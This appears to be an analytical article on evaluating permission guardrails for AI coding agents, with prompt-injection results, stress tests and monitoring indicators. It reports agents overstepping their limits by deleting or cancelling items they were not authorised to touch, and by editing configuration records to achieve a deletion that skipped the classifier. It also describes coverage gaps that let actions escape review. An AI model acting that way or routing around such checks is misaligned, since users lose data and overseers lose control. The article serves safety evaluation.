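These formulas apply to independent tests, and repeated attempts are often not independent. In the prompt-injection evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts against each Claude model in auto mode succeeded. If those attempts were independent, this result would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But repeating a scenario shows how reliably the system resists that scenario, and adds little about scenarios nobody has tried.

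The formula that converts correlated judges into independent ones also works for repeated tests. With *r* runs of each scenario and a correlation ρ between runs:

Effective tests = n / [1 + (r − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.5, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the upper bound is 2.3%. If every run of a scenario always has the same outcome, they are equivalent to 72, and the bound is about 4%. When no attempt succeeds, the results can't be used to estimate ρ, so 4% is the safer figure for new scenarios. The 5.83% attack success rate against Codex with Auto-review calls for the same caution, because the 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios.

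Even the 4% bound applies to the agent and its guardrail together, not to the guardrail's *m*. Without a guardrail, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded, or about two in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models. A guardrail that blocked both could still have an *m* of up to 78%.

Anthropic explains that the attacks had also been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models in the test. Later in August 2026, Willison (2026) described an outside researcher's attack that did get harmful code running in auto mode. In a few runs, the classifier then blocked the agent's attempt to stop the code.

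### An independent stress test

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the stress test that found an 81% miss rate for auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. In April 2026 they gave Claude Code 128 requests of the kind a developer might make to a colleague, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting stale branches. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many items they could refer to and whether they concerned a test system or a live one. For each request, they had a list of the items the agent was allowed to change. The forbidden items had names very similar to those of the permitted ones, and some belonged to other people.

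The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| Actions | *m* | *f* |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 17 of 32 (53%) | 6 of 57 (11%) |
| Restarting services | 3 of 4 (75%) | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| Deleting branches | 17 of 22 (77%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Deleting stored files | 78 of 84 (93%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

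Actions from the same request tend to be similar, so Ji and colleagues calculated the confidence interval for the overall *m* by resampling whole requests. The interval is 73.8% to 87.4%.

The other 93 actions, or 36.8%, were edits to project files, which auto mode exempts from the classifier because developers can review them later. But in this test, some of those files were the records that controlled jobs and stored data. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the record instead, with the same effect, though it was not trying to evade the guardrail. Teams that manage servers through configuration files could have the same problem.

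A coverage gap has the same effect as a bypass. Of the 142 hazardous actions, 51 were edits that the classifier never received, so even a perfect classifier would have left *m* at 36%.

Among the actions it did receive, the classifier blocked 30% of the hazardous ones and 32% of the harmless ones, so its blocks did nothing to separate the two. It was stricter on live systems than on test systems, which reduced *m* from 88.1% to 74.7% but raised *f* from 9.2% to 34.8%. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely in auto mode, only slightly more than the 38 it completed safely in bypass mode.

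### Why the result differs from Anthropic's 17%

The two tests sampled different hazards. Anthropic collected only actions that had already struck someone as wrong. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed forbidden items next to permitted ones and counted every change to a forbidden item, including changes that look entirely routine. They point out that the two figures don't contradict each other. The 81% also includes edits that skip the classifier.

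Many of the forbidden actions broke rules that the user had never stated. Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on later versions of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The agents submitted 143 forbidden actions to their guardrails, and 132 of these broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. Under the answer key, it could delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership.

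The researchers then added one sentence to each request that stated the permitted owner, environment and component, and submitted the same actions again.

| Guardrail | *m*, original request | *m*, scope stated | *f*, original request | *f*, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell for all three, although the drop in Codex's spurious blocks could be due to chance. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. However, the sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, while users would sometimes leave something out.

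The missing rules only partly justify these approvals. Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block include a case where a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest matching name, which might belong to someone else. By that standard, a guardrail should not treat an unstated limit as permission, and most of these approvals were missed hazards.

The classifier's model, rules and inputs have changed since April. In Yang and colleagues' first run, the newer version missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%). With so few forbidden actions, the interval for the miss rate *m* runs from about 35% to 72%, so the result does not show whether the classifier has improved. The newer agent also chose its own actions, and it sent the classifier far fewer forbidden ones than the 91 in the April test. Yang and colleagues did not count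 edits that skip the classifier, so the size of the newer version's coverage gap is unknown.

### Two results from Anthropic

Apollo Research's re-test is the best published example of a held-out set for a deployed guardrail. Apollo first gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode against them. Apollo then tested auto mode on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Testing the same attacks before and after the change showed these new misses, which a single overall rate would have hidden.

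The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% is a less rigorous measure, because it combines the held-out attacks with those Anthropic had worked on. If the held-out set also started at 12%, the two changes above would bring it to nearly 8%. Anthropic does not report how many attacks there were, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic warns that they are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The result is evidence that the changes helped against new attacks of this type, but it is not an estimate of *m* in ordinary use.

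Anthropic compared real sessions that had been flagged and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, though the two groups were not comparable. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

The difference could come from the flagging alone. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, and the safety systems flagged 950 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions. If 60 flagged sessions in each mode contained serious unrequested harm, those 60 would be 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions, even though auto mode had prevented nothing. This might happen if, for example, a blocked action made an otherwise harmless session look suspicious. Anthropic does not give the number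 of sessions in each group or the share of all sessions that were flagged. The sample also covers only users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

A random sample of all sessions in each mode would remove the problem with flagging. Randomly assigning users to modes would also control for differences in their work, but serious harm is rare, so the experiment would need very many sessions.

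### Who decides that a block was spurious

Users know what they wanted, so their overrides are some evidence that a block was spurious, and Auto-review's published approval rate relies on users' decisions. But people also approve dangerous commands, as most of the testers in Anthropic's study did. A team that counts every override as a spurious block will record many correct blocks as errors and may then loosen the guardrail.

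Benchmarks use an answer key instead. Ji and colleagues had a Claude model apply their key to each action, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Some of the disagreements were about whether editing a file directly was acceptable when the item was one the agent could change. Reversing all six labels would lower the overall *m* only from 81.0% to 79.6%.

A later benchmark, from *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses a program instead of a model for this step. It has 2,208 variants of 69 tasks, many of them based on real incidents. The program compares the files and services before and after each run and checks whether anything outside the permitted set has changed, so anyone can repeat the scoring and get the same result. The agents worked without approval prompts, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, they changed the wrong thing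 or went further than necessary. Such tasks could supply a guardrail test with hazards that agents actually propose, but whoever writes the permitted set still has to judge what the user authorised.

Timing can also make a block look spurious. Apollo Research asks whether a guardrail should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or only when the agent runs or publishes it. If a guardrail stops an agent from writing a dangerous script that it would never have run, reviewers may disagree about whether the block was spurious. The test's instructions have to define in advance when a guardrail should step in.

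A team could give a sample of blocks from real use to two reviewers who did not write the guardrail's rules. Each would see the user's messages, the action and its likely effects, and judge separately whether the action was authorised and whether it was harmful. A single label would hide cases such as the deletion of someone else's worthless temporary file, which is unauthorised but harmless. Where the reviewers disagree, they could ask the user a specific question, such as "Did you want the branches on the server deleted too?" Blocks that occurred because the guardrail reached no verdict belong in a separate group.

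Reviewers' mistakes distort the results much more for allowed actions than for blocked ones. Suppose reviewers mislabel 10% of spurious blocks as correct and 10% of correct blocks as spurious. Auto mode made 48 blocks in 10,000 actions, and they would count about 37 of these as spurious instead of 40, which hardly changes *f*. If they mislabelled just 1% of the allowed harmless actions as hazards, they would report about 100 missed hazards when there were fewer than two. A team that searches its logs for misses should therefore have a second person confirm each one.

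### What to monitor in use

Tests with planted hazards measure *m* for known types of hazard. Monitoring can reveal problems the tests left out and track things no test of the classifier can measure, such as how many people switch it off. The Norwegian group SINTEF has written guidelines for monitoring safety systems in plants this way. For a guardrail, a team could track at least five indicators.

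| Indicator | What a rise may mean | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks per session | The classifier is stricter, or lacks information about a new server or repository | It combines correct and spurious blocks |
| Share of blocks that users override | More blocks are spurious | Users also override correct blocks |
| Share of blocks that reviewers later uphold | The guardrail is more accurate | It also rises if agents propose more hazards |
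| Bypass share | People are losing patience, or have a task the guardrail does not allow | Bypassed sessions may contain more or fewer hazards than others |
| Incidents per 10,000 actions | The agent, the guardrail or another layer has become worse | It includes only harm that someone noticed |

Trębacz and colleagues already track several of these for Auto-review, including rejections and user overrides. They also monitor how often the agent asks for review, how much delay reviews add and which commands come up most often. Knowing the most frequent commands is particularly useful for reducing *f*, because a single missing entry in a list of trusted places can cause many blocks.

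The bypass share should include actions that fixed rules exempt, as well as sessions in which someone has turned the guardrail off. In Ji and colleagues' test, a dashboard covering only the classifier's decisions would have left out more than a third of the actions.

Changes in *f* show up quickly. If a team checks 10,000 actions a week, auto mode's published rates imply about 48 blocks, and chance alone would rarely push that above 62 unless blocks came in clusters. Changes in *m* take much longer to show up in incidents. If people notice half of all missed hazards, the team would expect 0.85 incidents a week, and 43% of weeks would have none. If *m* doubled to 34%, 18% of weeks would still have none, and it could take the team months to be confident that anything had changed. By contrast, a test with 300 planted hazards would give about 51 misses before the change and 102 after it.

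After an incident, the team should find out whether the action bypassed the guardrail, fell under an exemption, ran because a check failed open, or received a wrong verdict. Only a wrong verdict calls for a better classifier, and even then the recorded reasons may point to a different fault. After Yang and colleagues stated the permitted scope, Codex's reviewer correctly rated the user's authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 forbidden actions in one run, but still approved 16 of them, nearly always because it rated the possible harm as small or reversible. A more perceptive model might not help, because the reviewer had already identified the lack of permission. OpenAI would have to change how the policy weighs that lack against a low risk.
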